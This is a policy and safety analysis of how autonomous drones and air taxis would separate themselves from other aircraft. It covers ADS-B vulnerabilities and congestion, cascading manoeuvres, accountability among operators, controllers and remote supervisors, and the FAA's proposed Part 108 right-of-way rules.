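Spoofing can also give several aircraft the same wrong position. A receiver calculates its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from different satellites. If one transmitter sends all the false signals, those differences are the same everywhere in its range. Two drones a kilometre apart could then both report the same position, and each would try to avoid colliding with the other.

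A controller with radar coverage might notice an ADS-B position drifting away from the radar return, or several crews asking for headings at once. TCAS II would still measure the distance to other aircraft, since it times their replies. A drone that relies on ADS-B In is more vulnerable, because jamming could remove its own position and those of nearby aircraft at once, and it may be flying too low for the controller's radar.

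### Crowded frequencies

Messages can also disappear because too many aircraft are transmitting. An ADS-B message on 1090 MHz lasts 120 microseconds, and aircraft do not take turns to send. If a second message starts less than 120 microseconds before or after the first, the two overlap and a receiver may lose both. If transmissions occur at random, the chance of avoiding an overlap is:

chance of a clear message = e^(−2 × messages per second × message length in seconds)

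Suppose that each drone sends six messages a second and that nothing else uses the frequency:

| Drones within range | Messages per second | Messages that arrive clear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 87% |
| 500 | 3,000 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6% |

Real receivers can often recover the stronger of two overlapping messages, so they would do better than this. But airliners' broadcasts, radar replies and TCAS II replies already share the frequency, so heavy drone traffic would obstruct the replies TCAS II needs as well as the drones' own broadcasts. An airliner at 35,000 feet has a line of sight to drones at 400 feet up to about 255 nautical miles away, so it could receive signals from several cities' drones at once if they transmitted at full power.

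In the US, small drones may not transmit ADS-B Out without the FAA's permission, GAO reports. Drones operating under the general flight rules may transmit it if they have a flight plan and their operator keeps two-way contact with ATC. The restrictions leave small drones to detect other aircraft, and small drones must give way to all of them.

Congestion can destroy messages, or delay them if a radio waits for a free moment or resends. A late message can be more misleading than a missing one, because software that does not check the message's age will treat it as current. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* warns that old or corrupted data can also spread between the transponder, the cockpit displays and the autopilot. A controller would see only an aircraft responding to a situation that had already changed.

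### Aircraft that send nothing

Software can allow for an aircraft that stops transmitting, but it has no record of one that never transmitted. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without ADS-B Out, often below 500 feet, where drones also fly.

Equipment can also fail or stay switched off. In March 2011 a Delta aircraft took off with an inactive transponder and came too close to three others before its crew resolved the problem, according to *Safety vs. Security* (2019). TCAS II units cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is inactive, and a controller would see it only on primary radar, without its label or altitude.

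Drones can use cameras or microphones to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, or their operators can use ground radar. Drone companies and others told GAO that ADS-B works better than these sensors. Some thought a combination could be safer, but the extra equipment adds weight. Cameras also give a drone little time to react. If a helicopter flying at 60 metres a second and a drone flying at 20 approach head-on, the gap between them shrinks by 80 metres a second. A camera that detects the helicopter at 1 kilometre gives the drone 12.5 seconds to identify it and move.

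The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, told GAO that five of its 37 drone investigations since 2006 involved a mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft. That number does not show how often collisions happened because an aircraft was not transmitting.

### When correct manoeuvres create a new conflict

Aircraft can also fail as a group even when every message arrives and every manoeuvre is reasonable. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) gives an example with four aircraft. Two are on a collision course, and so are two others nearby. TCAS II resolves each conflict separately, but one aircraft from the first pair descends towards a climbing aircraft from the second.

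Suppose one pair is at 36,000 feet and the other is at 35,000 feet. If the descending and climbing aircraft each move 300 feet, 400 feet remain between them, less than the 600 feet that TCAS II seeks at that height. If both crews overreact and each move 650 feet, the aircraft pass through each other's height. The units would issue new RAs on detecting the new threat, but with less time left. This is an illustration, and the survey does not estimate how often it would happen.

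The danger grows with density. Suppose that a drone dodges 50 metres to the side and flies 300 metres before returning to its route. It uses 0.015 square kilometres of airspace that it would otherwise have left free. If other drones are spread evenly at the same height, the expected number of new conflicts is:

new conflicts per manoeuvre = drones per square kilometre × 0.015

Suppose each new conflict makes one more drone manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre causes fewer than one new conflict on average, the chain eventually ends. The average total number of manoeuvres, counting the first, is then 1 ÷ (1 − average new conflicts per manoeuvre).

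| Drones per square kilometre | New conflicts per manoeuvre | Average total manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | No limit |

The drones in this calculation choose a path around one aircraft without checking for a third. Software that checked first would do much better, and spreading the traffic over five heights would cut the new conflicts to a fifth. But the calculation shows why a rule that works for two drones can fail in a crowd. A controller would see turns spreading outwards from the first conflict and might not be able to stop them by moving any single aircraft.

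Oscillation is another risk. Suppose two drones are flying straight towards each other and both find more room to the east. Both move east, receive each other's new position, find the way blocked again and move back west. If they start 200 metres apart, approach at 40 metres a second and update once a second, they have about five attempts before they meet. A fixed rule, such as both turning right, prevents this case. A short random wait can also break the pattern without any messages, but it makes the drones harder for a controller to predict.

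In a deadlock, aircraft stop because each is waiting for another to move. Drone A waits for B to leave a landing pad, B waits for C to clear the exit route, and C waits in that route for A to move. Each has a good reason to wait, but their batteries are draining. On a controller's screen, they would look like three drones hovering normally. Sabet's simulated drones deadlocked at busy pads even though they were negotiating, so better communication alone will not prevent deadlocks.

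### What each defence costs

Digital signatures are the most direct defence against forged messages. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and receivers check the signature with a matching public key. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to a particular aircraft. In Sabet's tests, authentication stopped every forged message.

How much data signing adds depends on the radio. An ADS-B message on 1090 MHz has room for 56 bits of data, but a common type of digital signature needs 512 bits. Signing one message would require sending ten more messages on a frequency that is already crowded. A modern drone radio sending 300-byte messages could include the same signature by making each message about a fifth longer.

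Existing aircraft are a harder problem, because their TCAS II units and transponders cannot sign messages. While these aircraft remain in service, receivers must either ignore unsigned messages, which could cause a collision, or accept them, which lets forgeries through. The false aircraft near Washington looked like one with an old transponder, so adding signatures to newer equipment would not have stopped those alerts.

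Keys also have to work across borders. An airliner registered in Brazil and flying to Portugal needs its certificate accepted there and in every country on the way, so governments would have to agree on which authorities to trust. One careless or compromised authority could then certify false aircraft that others would accept. If someone steals a key, every receiver needs to learn that it is invalid, including those on aircraft without an internet connection. Certificates that expire within hours limit the damage, but an aircraft that cannot renew in time would lose its authenticated status in flight. A country that stopped accepting another's certificates during a political dispute would create the same problem for a whole fleet.

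Cross-checks can catch wrong positions as well as forgeries. Ground software can compare a broadcast position with radar data, and a drone can compare it with images from its own camera. Both checks need extra equipment, and someone has to decide what to do when the sources disagree.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 resolution advisories (RAs) are false and a camera misses 10% of real aircraft. The camera shows nothing for the 10 false aircraft, but it also misses 99 of the 990 real ones. So when it shows nothing, there is a 91% chance that the other aircraft is real, and an autonomous aircraft should follow the RA. Now suppose a false transmitter nearby makes 900 of the 1,000 RAs false. The camera shows nothing for those 900 and misses 10 of the 100 real aircraft, so the chance that the other aircraft is real falls to about 1%.

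One alert is not enough to determine which situation an aircraft is in. A ground service monitoring many aircraft could detect the pattern and warn crews and controllers, although even a 1% chance of a collision may be too high to justify ignoring a resolution advisory (RA). The FAA does not yet continuously monitor for this kind of interference, and its officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason. It can investigate only after someone reports a problem.

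Expiry times protect against late messages and old agreements, but they require aircraft to agree on the time. Many aircraft get the time from the same satellites that supply their position, so spoofing the satellite signals could make a valid message look expired or an old one look current. An independent onboard clock would help, but it adds weight and expense, and it needs occasional correction because it drifts.

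The last defence is a fallback that needs no messages, such as keeping to assigned heights, slowing down or landing at a reserved site. This reduces the number of drones an area can hold. If drones normally fly 100 metres apart but need 200 metres without messages, the same area can hold only a quarter as many. The other three-quarters would have to leave or land just as coordination failed, and they could create new conflicts on the way. Operators would need to keep normal traffic low enough for the fallback or reserve enough exits and landing sites for the excess. A controller who knew the fallback routes in advance could keep helicopters and airliners away from them without receiving any messages from the drones.

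## Who is responsible for separation when aircraft separate themselves?

When two aircraft come too close today, a pilot or a controller has to explain why. In self-separation, aircraft or their operators would maintain separation without a controller, and software would make most of the decisions. A person or a company has to answer to the regulator for those decisions, because software can't be held accountable.

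### What pilots and controllers answer for now

Under visual flight rules (VFR), pilots are responsible for staying "well clear" of each other, a distance they judge themselves. They must also stay away from clouds so that they can see. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the controller is responsible for separation, and the crew must follow the clearance unless an emergency requires immediate action. Wing, Lacher and colleagues point out in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (2025) that the controller remains accountable even when the technology fails.

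Nobody has calculated the collision risk that remains when pilots separate themselves visually or when controllers separate them. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators and the public have generally accepted the safety record of visual flight, although recent mid-air collisions have increased scrutiny of it. Self-separation software has no such record, so its developers will have to quantify its collision risk.

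Neither visual nor instrument flight rules suit an aircraft that has no pilot and agrees manoeuvres with other aircraft. Visual rules depend on a pilot seeing other traffic. Detect-and-avoid systems can partly replace the pilot's sight, but current ones detect conflicts a minute or two ahead at most and do not use other aircraft's intent. Under instrument rules, every change of path needs a controller's approval, so two aircraft that reached an agreement in a second would have to wait for permission to carry it out, and the agreement might expire first.

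### Keeping autonomous aircraft under controllers

One answer is to accept that delay and treat autonomous aircraft like any other IFR traffic. A single person then has authority over all the aircraft in a conflict, and everyone knows who that person is. The US military and other government agencies have flown remotely piloted aircraft this way in shared airspace for more than two decades.

Joby and NASA have tested whether controllers could handle air taxis with their present tools. Flying reports that they simulated up to 45 air taxis at a time in the busy airspace around a major airport. Joby's air taxi product lead, Tom Prevot, concluded that air taxis could operate alongside airport traffic with existing tools and procedures. But the simulation used prearranged routes and dedicated controller positions, so a real service run the same way would need staff for those positions. The simulation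 also included pilots, who could each answer the radio.

Controllers' associations have reason to prefer clear authority. IFATCA's policy is that uncrewed aircraft sharing airspace with other traffic must comply fully with ICAO's requirements, and that controllers should not be liable for accidents involving aircraft that fail to comply. Its objection to displaying resolution advisories also applies to agreements between aircraft, because an automatic message does not confirm that either aircraft is complying. Flying's account of the Joby work mentions representatives of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the US controllers' union, but their interest in piloted air taxis is not an endorsement of self-separation.

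The main argument against this position is capacity. If air taxis flew in single file at 120 knots with 3 nautical miles between them, one route could carry 40 an hour:

120 nautical miles an hour ÷ 3 nautical miles = 40 aircraft an hour

With half a nautical mile between aircraft, it could carry 240. No controller could give individual spoken instructions to that many aircraft, so companies planning large fleets want different rules.

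### A new mode of flight

NASA's proposal, Digital Flight, would add a third set of flight rules beside VFR and IFR. The operator would be responsible for separation, much as a pilot is under VFR, but software would maintain it in any weather. Lacher and colleagues cite in support ICAO's long-term concept, which makes the airspace user responsible for separation unless safety or the design of the system requires a separation service.

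The software would have three levels of ability. At the simplest level, the software keeps an aircraft clear of others using only their positions and velocities. At the second, aircraft also share their intent and follow common right-of-way rules, so each can predict what the others will do. At the most advanced level, two aircraft exchange messages to agree on a manoeuvre and a minimum distance for that encounter. Each level could allow aircraft to fly closer together than the one before.

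NASA lists twelve practices that the software would have to follow, including deferring to VFR and IFR aircraft and coordinating with ATC in controlled airspace. These practices make Digital Flight easier for other pilots to accept, but so far they are headings without the detailed rules a programmer would need.

Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025) develops a similar idea for each class of airspace. Where ATC controls all traffic or at least requires radio contact, controllers would handle automated aircraft much like IFR flights. They could delegate separation between two aircraft, as they do now when a pilot has another aircraft in sight. In Class E, the US airspace where controllers separate only IFR flights, an automated aircraft could fly without a clearance or radio contact. It would have to keep clear of IFR traffic in cloud, because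 the IFR crew could not see it. Boeing has a commercial interest in these rules because it owns Wisk, which plans an air taxi with no cockpit.

Self-separation is a much older idea than air taxis. In the 1990s, researchers studied "free flight", in which airline crews would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. Simulations at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, suggested that crews could do this in traffic considerably denser than Europe's at the time. However, Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2001 that in heavy traffic, controllers who only monitored self-separating aircraft were slower to detect conflicts than those who were directing the traffic. These studies assumed a crew in every cockpit, so they did not test fleets without pilots. But the finding about controllers is a strong reason not to rely on them as a backup for software.

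### Reserving airspace

Regulators could instead give autonomous aircraft their own corridors or blocks of airspace. Boeing calls this Class X and presents it as an addition to automated flight elsewhere. The aircraft would separate themselves when traffic was light, and ground software would take over when it was heavy, giving each aircraft an entry time and resolving conflicts. Controllers would not manage individual flights, but they could open or close the airspace and limit how many aircraft used it.

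Reserving airspace for automated aircraft is the easiest arrangement to explain, because two systems never manage the same airspace. Its weakness is where other traffic enters or leaves. Boeing limits Class X to automated aircraft but also wants other traffic to cross it easily, and does not explain who would separate a crossing helicopter from the aircraft inside. Reserved airspace also leaves less room for other aircraft. A corridor past an airport may be empty for most of the day while helicopter pilots fly around it.

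| Arrangement | Who keeps the aircraft apart | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Existing IFR | Controller | Approves every change of path |
| Digital Flight | Each aircraft's operator | Separates IFR flights; may have to step in if an operator fails |
| Automated Flight Rules, busiest airspace | Controller, who may delegate a pair | Handles the aircraft much like an IFR flight |
| Automated Flight Rules, Class E | Each aircraft's operator | Provides no separation service to it |
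| Class X, light traffic | The operators | Sets capacity and conditions |
| Class X, heavy traffic | A ground service | Sets capacity and conditions |

A country could combine these arrangements. Controllers could handle the first few aircraft under IFR, and the regulator could reserve a corridor once there were enough flights to justify it. Self-separation among other traffic needs the most evidence, because a mistake there can endanger people who never agreed to take part.

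### Who answers, to whom and for what

Lacher and colleagues distinguish three concepts that people often confuse. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, authority is the power to make decisions about it, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. An operator can give software responsibility and authority, but accountability has to stay with a person or an organisation. Accountability is also separate from liability, the legal duty to pay for injury or damage, which courts decide.

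Under Digital Flight, the operator would answer to the regulator for separation. A company that supplied it with traffic data would answer to the operator and probably also to the regulator. Similarly, aircraft repair companies already answer both to the airlines that hire them and to the authority that licenses them. The software's developer would answer to the regulator for the certified product.

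Operators would also have less formal obligations to each other and to ATC. If one operator's aircraft kept ignoring the right-of-way rules, another operator could complain to the regulator, which could then act. Lacher and colleagues consider some ambiguity acceptable because aviation has good procedures for learning from mistakes, but they expect people to tolerate it less when a machine made the decision.

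Wing and colleagues propose a standard, called required conflict management performance, that would define what the operator is responsible for. The regulator would assess the operator's entire system, including its navigation, traffic data, radio links and software, and approve it for a certain minimum distance from other aircraft. A less accurate system could qualify with a larger distance. If an aircraft approved for half a nautical mile met one approved for a full nautical mile, both would keep the full mile apart. Near an IFR flight, self-separating aircraft would use the minimum that applies to IFR traffic there.

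The operator would also have to keep losses of separation below a set rate. Regulators could not count on TCAS II or any other collision avoidance system when they set it, because ICAO's concept excludes that layer from the calculation. Wing and colleagues do not propose a figure. Suppose that regulators allowed one loss of separation in 100,000 flight hours, and that 1,000 aircraft each flew eight hours a day:

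1,000 × 8 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = about 29 losses a year

An operator could therefore meet the standard and still occasionally lose separation. A rate is useful for deciding whether to approve a system, but it doesn't show who was at fault in a particular incident.

### A turn towards an airliner

Suppose cargo aircraft A and air taxi B belong to different operators and are flying under Digital Flight in Class E airspace. Their paths cross, so they agree by radio that B will turn right. The turn points B at C, a small airliner that ATC is controlling. C is at the same height, 8 nautical miles away. B flies at 120 knots and C at 180, so they close at 5 nautical miles a minute. If the IFR separation minimum is 3 nautical miles, B and C will lose separation in one minute.

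The controller has not heard the agreement and may not have a radio link with B. B's turn becomes clear on the screen after one or two radar sweeps. The controller can then tell C's crew to turn, probably in time if the controller notices at once.

Lacher and colleagues recommend dividing a task into smaller functions until each has one accountable party. Otherwise, they warn, the result can be confusion, gaps in safety or scapegoating. Applied to this case, their scheme gives roughly the following:

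| Function | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Supplying data about C | The traffic data provider, to B's operator and probably the regulator |
| Checking B's new path against C | B's operator |
| Proposing a manoeuvre that B can safely fly | A's operator, but only informally |
| Flying the agreed turn accurately | B's operator |
| Separating C from other IFR flights | The controller |

B's operator bears the most responsibility, because B moved towards an aircraft it had to give way to. That seems right if B's software ignored C or never checked for it. If the provider left C out of its data, the provider should be responsible for the omission, and B's operator for choosing that provider.

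The case is harder if B had no good option. Perhaps terrain blocked a left turn, B could not climb fast enough, and continuing straight would have brought it too close to A. B should then have refused the proposal, and A should have moved instead. But if A's software would not yield its right of way, the wrong operator would be blamed under a rule that considers only the aircraft that turned. Both aircraft should have to check an agreement against nearby traffic before making it, especially since one manoeuvre can set off others in dense traffic.

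Responsibility changes under other arrangements. In the busiest airspace under Boeing's rules, B would need the controller's approval to turn unless the controller had delegated B's separation from A. That delegation would not cover C, so the controller would have to limit it, for example by telling B to stay south of a certain line. In Class X, A and B would normally be away from C. If B had to leave the corridor to avoid A, the ground service would have to warn ATC.

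### One supervisor and three aircraft

Operators want one person to oversee several aircraft, mainly to reduce costs. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers one supervisor for every three aircraft essential to affordable air taxi flights. According to AVweb, NASA is studying remote supervision partly because demand for cargo flights is growing and the supply of pilots is limited.

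The four-day simulation that Wisk and NASA announced in July 2026 connected Wisk's laboratory with a full-scale control tower simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Wisk's supervisors oversaw aircraft flying fixed IFR routes between two airfields about 65 kilometres apart, while controllers supplied by NASA spoke to the supervisors using existing procedures. Some runs included emergencies. Brinkmann, who interviewed Wisk's lead programme manager for operations, reports that these runs included abandoned landings, diversions and simultaneous emergencies.

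The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks waited and how well supervisors understood the situation. They measured workload with two questionnaires. In NASA's Task Load Index, people rate several kinds of demand, such as mental effort and time pressure. On the Bedford scale, they rate how much spare capacity they have for other tasks.

Wisk (2026) claims the simulation supports the idea that one person can feasibly supervise three aircraft, but its announcement gives no results for any of these measures. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated. Without the response times or the number of mistakes, nobody outside the project can judge how close the supervisors came to being overloaded. AIN reports that Wisk gave no date for moving from the simulator to flight.

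Earlier NASA research, presented in January 2026, suggested that more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person. According to Aerospace America, one of the researchers cautioned that the results might not apply generally. Three aircraft per person is therefore plausible, but the safe number depends on how often the aircraft need help and whether they need it at the same time.

The radio alone shows why. Suppose that each aircraft needs a 15-second exchange with a controller every two minutes on average. If calls come at random, a standard queueing formula gives a rough estimate of how long a controller waits for an exchange to finish:

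average time to finish = length of exchange ÷ (1 − share of time the supervisor is busy)

| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time on the radio | Average time to finish an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 17 seconds |
| 3 | 37.5% | 24 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 60 seconds |

The delay grows slowly at first and then quickly. In practice it would be worse, because supervisors have other work and their aircraft may be under different controllers on different frequencies. An emergency on one aircraft could leave no one to answer for the other two just when a controller needs to move them.

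In the Wisk simulation, autonomous aircraft flew IFR routes and controllers managed them with today's procedures, which is evidence for keeping such aircraft under controllers. The published account describes no agreements between aircraft, so it is little help in understanding how controllers would supervise aircraft that separate themselves.

### Answering for an agreement made in under a second

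A remote supervisor cannot approve an agreement that two aircraft make in less than a second. If the data link takes half a second in total and the supervisor takes five seconds to react, A and B will have begun the manoeuvre before a correction reaches B. At the closing speed in the example above, B and C would by then be almost half a nautical mile closer together. This assumes the supervisor was watching B rather than talking to a controller about another aircraft.

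Aviation already has systems that nobody overrides from moment to moment. Lacher and colleagues give the example of the computer that controls fuel flow in most modern jet engines, which has no manual override. The pilot is responsible for using an approved engine properly and for what they do if it fails, but not for each change in fuel flow.

Comparing separation software to an engine computer is useful but incomplete. An engine computer controls one engine on one aircraft, and engineers can test it against known physical limits. Separation software has to respond to other companies' software, which may change with the next update, so an operator could test its own aircraft thoroughly and still be surprised by how another operator's aircraft behaves.

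Pilots who follow resolution advisories act on a computer's decision, but they can refuse a dangerous advisory. A supervisor who learns of an agreement between aircraft only after the turn has begun has much less control.

The operator should answer for the agreement itself, because the operator chose the software and decided where to use it. Making the supervisor answer for it would be unfair and not very useful. Supervisors can reasonably answer for matters within their control, such as launching an aircraft with a known fault or ignoring a warning. Operators may be tempted to add a broader duty to "monitor separation" to the supervisor's job description, but that would hold supervisors responsible for accidents they have no means to prevent.

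### When a controller may suspend self-separation

Wing and colleagues want self-separation to work without a pilot or controller as backup. A controller could still act to prevent an accident, but designers could not count on it. This is a sensible design rule, and the free-flight experiments support it, but it does not specify what a controller may order or when the aircraft must obey.

Boeing gives controllers more explicit powers over the airspace. They could close Class X or reduce its capacity, and every automated aircraft would have to be able to switch to IFR or VFR. But an aircraft would need a clearance before switching to IFR in flight. If a controller suspended self-separation for 30 aircraft at once and each clearance took 10 seconds to speak and read back, the last aircraft would wait five minutes. Each supervisor with three aircraft would also have to read back three clearances,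 perhaps while handling the problem that caused the suspension.

Controllers should therefore usually suspend self-separation in stages. They could stop new aircraft from entering, then clear a strip of airspace for a particular flight, and let the rest leave using their own software. European controllers can already close U-space to drones in a similar way. Ordering every aircraft onto IFR at once would make sense only if the self-separation software had become more dangerous than the delay.

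The controller also needs authority over a single aircraft that threatens IFR traffic. In the earlier case, the controller would need a direct way to tell B to stop its turn, but B has already agreed with A to make that turn. If B follows the instruction without telling A, the instruction could cause the collision that the agreement was meant to prevent, just as a controller's instruction can cause a collision when it contradicts a resolution advisory. B's software would have to cancel the agreement with A, find a path clear of both aircraft and tell the controller if it could not comply.

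A workable rule would allow a controller to intervene when:

- a self-separating aircraft is likely to lose separation from a flight under ATC;
- an aircraft has departed from its declared path or stopped sending its position; or
- a failure of navigation, radio or traffic data affects several aircraft.

Software would have to raise the alarm in the last two cases, because a controller busy with other traffic may notice too late.

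The rule would also have to specify when responsibility passes from the operator to the controller. The safest point is when the aircraft confirms that it has accepted the controller's instruction and ended any agreement that conflicts with it. Until then, the operator should remain responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic, and the controller for the flights already under ATC. If responsibility passed as soon as the controller spoke, the controller would be responsible for an aircraft that might not have received the instruction. If it never passed, an operator might have to answer for the result of a controller's order.

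## What do present rules and standards require?

The rules in force deal mainly with position broadcasts and last-second avoidance. Most airliners, for example, must carry equipment that exchanges avoidance messages with other aircraft. No similar US or European rule covers autonomous aircraft that agree earlier on which of them will give way. A US proposal would add duties for drones and for the ground services that coordinate them, but only drafts and voluntary standards still cover direct negotiation between aircraft.

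A standard becomes binding only when a regulator requires compliance. Bodies such as RTCA and EUROCAE write standards for how equipment must perform, the regulator may approve equipment that meets them, and an operating rule may then require aircraft to carry it. The process can stall at any point. The FAA set minimum performance standards for the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, which would let aircraft that are exempt from the ADS-B Out requirement broadcast their position. GAO reported that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of development costs.

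| Function | Binding | Proposed | Voluntary standard or draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position broadcast | ADS-B Out in certain US airspace; Remote ID for drones; electronic position reports in uncontrolled U-space | Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would often have to yield to drones; ADS-B In on more aircraft | RTCA's DO-282C, which the FAA may accept for portable devices |
| Collision avoidance | TCAS II or an accepted alternative on most airliners | Detect and avoid for drones beyond the pilot's sight | ACAS Xu and sXu for drones |
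| Direct negotiation | Only the coordination built into airliners' collision avoidance | None | IEEE P1920.2 (draft); 3GPP's radio specifications |
| Ground services | EU certification of U-space services; FAA acceptance case by case | FAA certification under Part 146 | ASTM F3548 |
| Spectrum | National radio rules, with a temporary US waiver for cellular tests | No dedicated band for drone negotiation | 3GPP's radio specifications |

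### Broadcasts and collision avoidance today

In the United States, aircraft need ADS-B Out in almost all airspace at 10,000 feet and above, around larger airports, and down to the ground within 30 nautical miles of the busiest ones. A crop duster or a light aircraft flying low over farmland usually doesn't need it. Congress has also barred the FAA from requiring it on some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers.

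ICAO and the EU require collision avoidance equipment on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers. ICAO also sets the format of the coordination messages, so airliners from different countries can coordinate with each other. ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft apply to international flights under instrument flight rules with a remote pilot in charge, and do not cover how two delivery drones would agree on a landing order.

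European rules go further than American ones in making low-flying aircraft visible to drones. Crewed aircraft in uncontrolled U-space airspace must report their position and can do so with ADS-B Out or ADS-L, a lighter format that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published for cheap, low-power transmitters. In January 2026 the FAA was still asking the public which devices of this kind existed.

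### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River, just before the jet was to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The controller had approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear of the jet by sight. TCAS II gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but it could not tell them to climb because it issues no resolution advisories that close to the ground. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out.

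The accident led to proposals to require ADS-B In, which can show a crew the traffic around them. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, and would narrow the exemptions for military flights. In February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under the procedure used.

The two parts of the bill depend on each other, because a receiver in every cockpit would be much less useful if helicopters could switch off their transmitters. The receiver requirement would do little to help crews detect the small drones that the FAA bars from using ADS-B Out.

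### What Part 108 would require of a drone

The FAA's proposal for drones would create two new sets of rules. Part 108 would cover flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply data for those flights. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months after the deadline Congress had set in law. The same law gave the agency 16 months from publication, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. Ryan reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the text on 10 July and still had it on 3 December. The details below come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ. Until a final rule is issued, operators must keep applying for waivers.

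Part 108 would apply to drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) that fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that larger operators would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once, so the proposal sets no general ratio of drones to people.

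The proposal would require every drone to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. In Class B and Class C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas, drones would also have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. TTP's *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, a consultancy's early reading of the proposal, estimates that the stricter requirement would apply to about 4% of the country's populated area, where about 17% of its people live. Delivery companies could therefore serve most suburbs without the extra sensors.

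The proposal would also change who has to yield. Under the present rules, small drones must yield to every other aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, describes a presumption that the drone has right of way, with four exceptions. The last row of the table comes from the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), a summary by a trade body that opposes the change.

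| Situation | Who yields |
|---|---|
| The crewed aircraft is broadcasting through ADS-B Out or another approved device | Drone |
| The aircraft meet in Class B or Class C airspace | Drone |
| The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| The aircraft meet over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
| None of these applies | Crewed aircraft |
| The drone is in a "shielded" area, such as within 50 feet of a power line | Crewed aircraft, even if it is broadcasting |

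These rules determine which aircraft has priority without any exchange of messages. A drone's software can apply them as soon as it has the drone's position and can tell whether the other aircraft is broadcasting. This is much simpler than negotiation, and a pilot can learn the rules in advance. But the rules give neither side a way to report that it cannot comply.

### When the pilot has to find the drone

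The hardest case is a meeting over open country with an aircraft that does not broadcast. There the pilot would have to yield, and the drone would not need equipment to detect the aircraft at all. Suppose that a pilot flying at 60 metres a second first sees a drone 400 metres ahead, coming the other way at 20 metres a second:

400 metres ÷ 80 metres a second = 5 seconds

TCAS II allows a crew five seconds to begin responding to an initial resolution advisory, and a pilot who looks away briefly could use up that time.

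The FAA knew about this weakness before it made the proposal. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should yield to drones. FAA officials told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military flights that may switch it off. The proposal kept the basic idea but added the exceptions and a plan for a cheap, portable device that would let a pilot keep the right of way.

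Balloon pilots object that they cannot dodge a powered drone and that the portable device does not yet exist, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). A group of pilots' and business aviation associations wants crewed aircraft to have the right of way everywhere. Agricultural pilots worry most about the shielded areas, where the FAA expects no crewed aircraft. The National Agricultural Aviation Association points out that firefighters, crop dusters, police and air ambulances fly low enough to enter them.

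Drone companies have a reasonable case against requiring every drone to detect every aircraft. Sensors that can find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position are heavier and less effective than an ADS-B receiver, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something. Wing argued that a general requirement would add weight and complexity without enough benefit in every operation, according to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*. The Air Line Pilots Association strongly opposed shifting any responsibility from drone operators to the pilots of crewed aircraft.

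A third option is to require all low-flying aircraft to broadcast. Some commenters called this the only workable protection, but the FAA had already decided against requiring ADS-B Out on crewed aircraft below 500 feet because of the cost. If regulators want pilots to pay for a device so that drones can avoid them, there is a good argument for subsidising it. Reliable Robotics has suggested rebates, though it has its own interest in the matter because broadcasting would give its large aircraft the right of way over small drones.

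### When a broadcast does not arrive

The proposed right of way depends on what a crewed aircraft transmits, and a drone cannot act on a signal it does not receive. Hills block ADS-B signals, so a drone in the next valley might receive nothing from a helicopter that is broadcasting correctly. The drone's software could not distinguish that helicopter from an aircraft without a transmitter.

Portable devices would make such cases more common. A government report on tests in 2024 found that the signal depends on where in the cockpit the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built. These losses multiply. Suppose that each of the three halves the power that gets out, so that only an eighth remains. Range falls with the square root of power:

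5 kilometres × √(1/8) = about 1.8 kilometres

At a closing speed of 80 metres a second, the drone would have 22 seconds to react instead of 62. The pilot would have the right of way throughout and would probably expect the drone to give way.

In January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days to ask about these devices. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments it had received by then discussed the right of way. The agency asked how soon devices could reach the market, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. It also asked whether the standard for such devices in RTCA's DO-282C would be suitable. A fault warning could alert the pilot to a dead battery, but not to the aircraft's metal frame blocking the signal in one direction.

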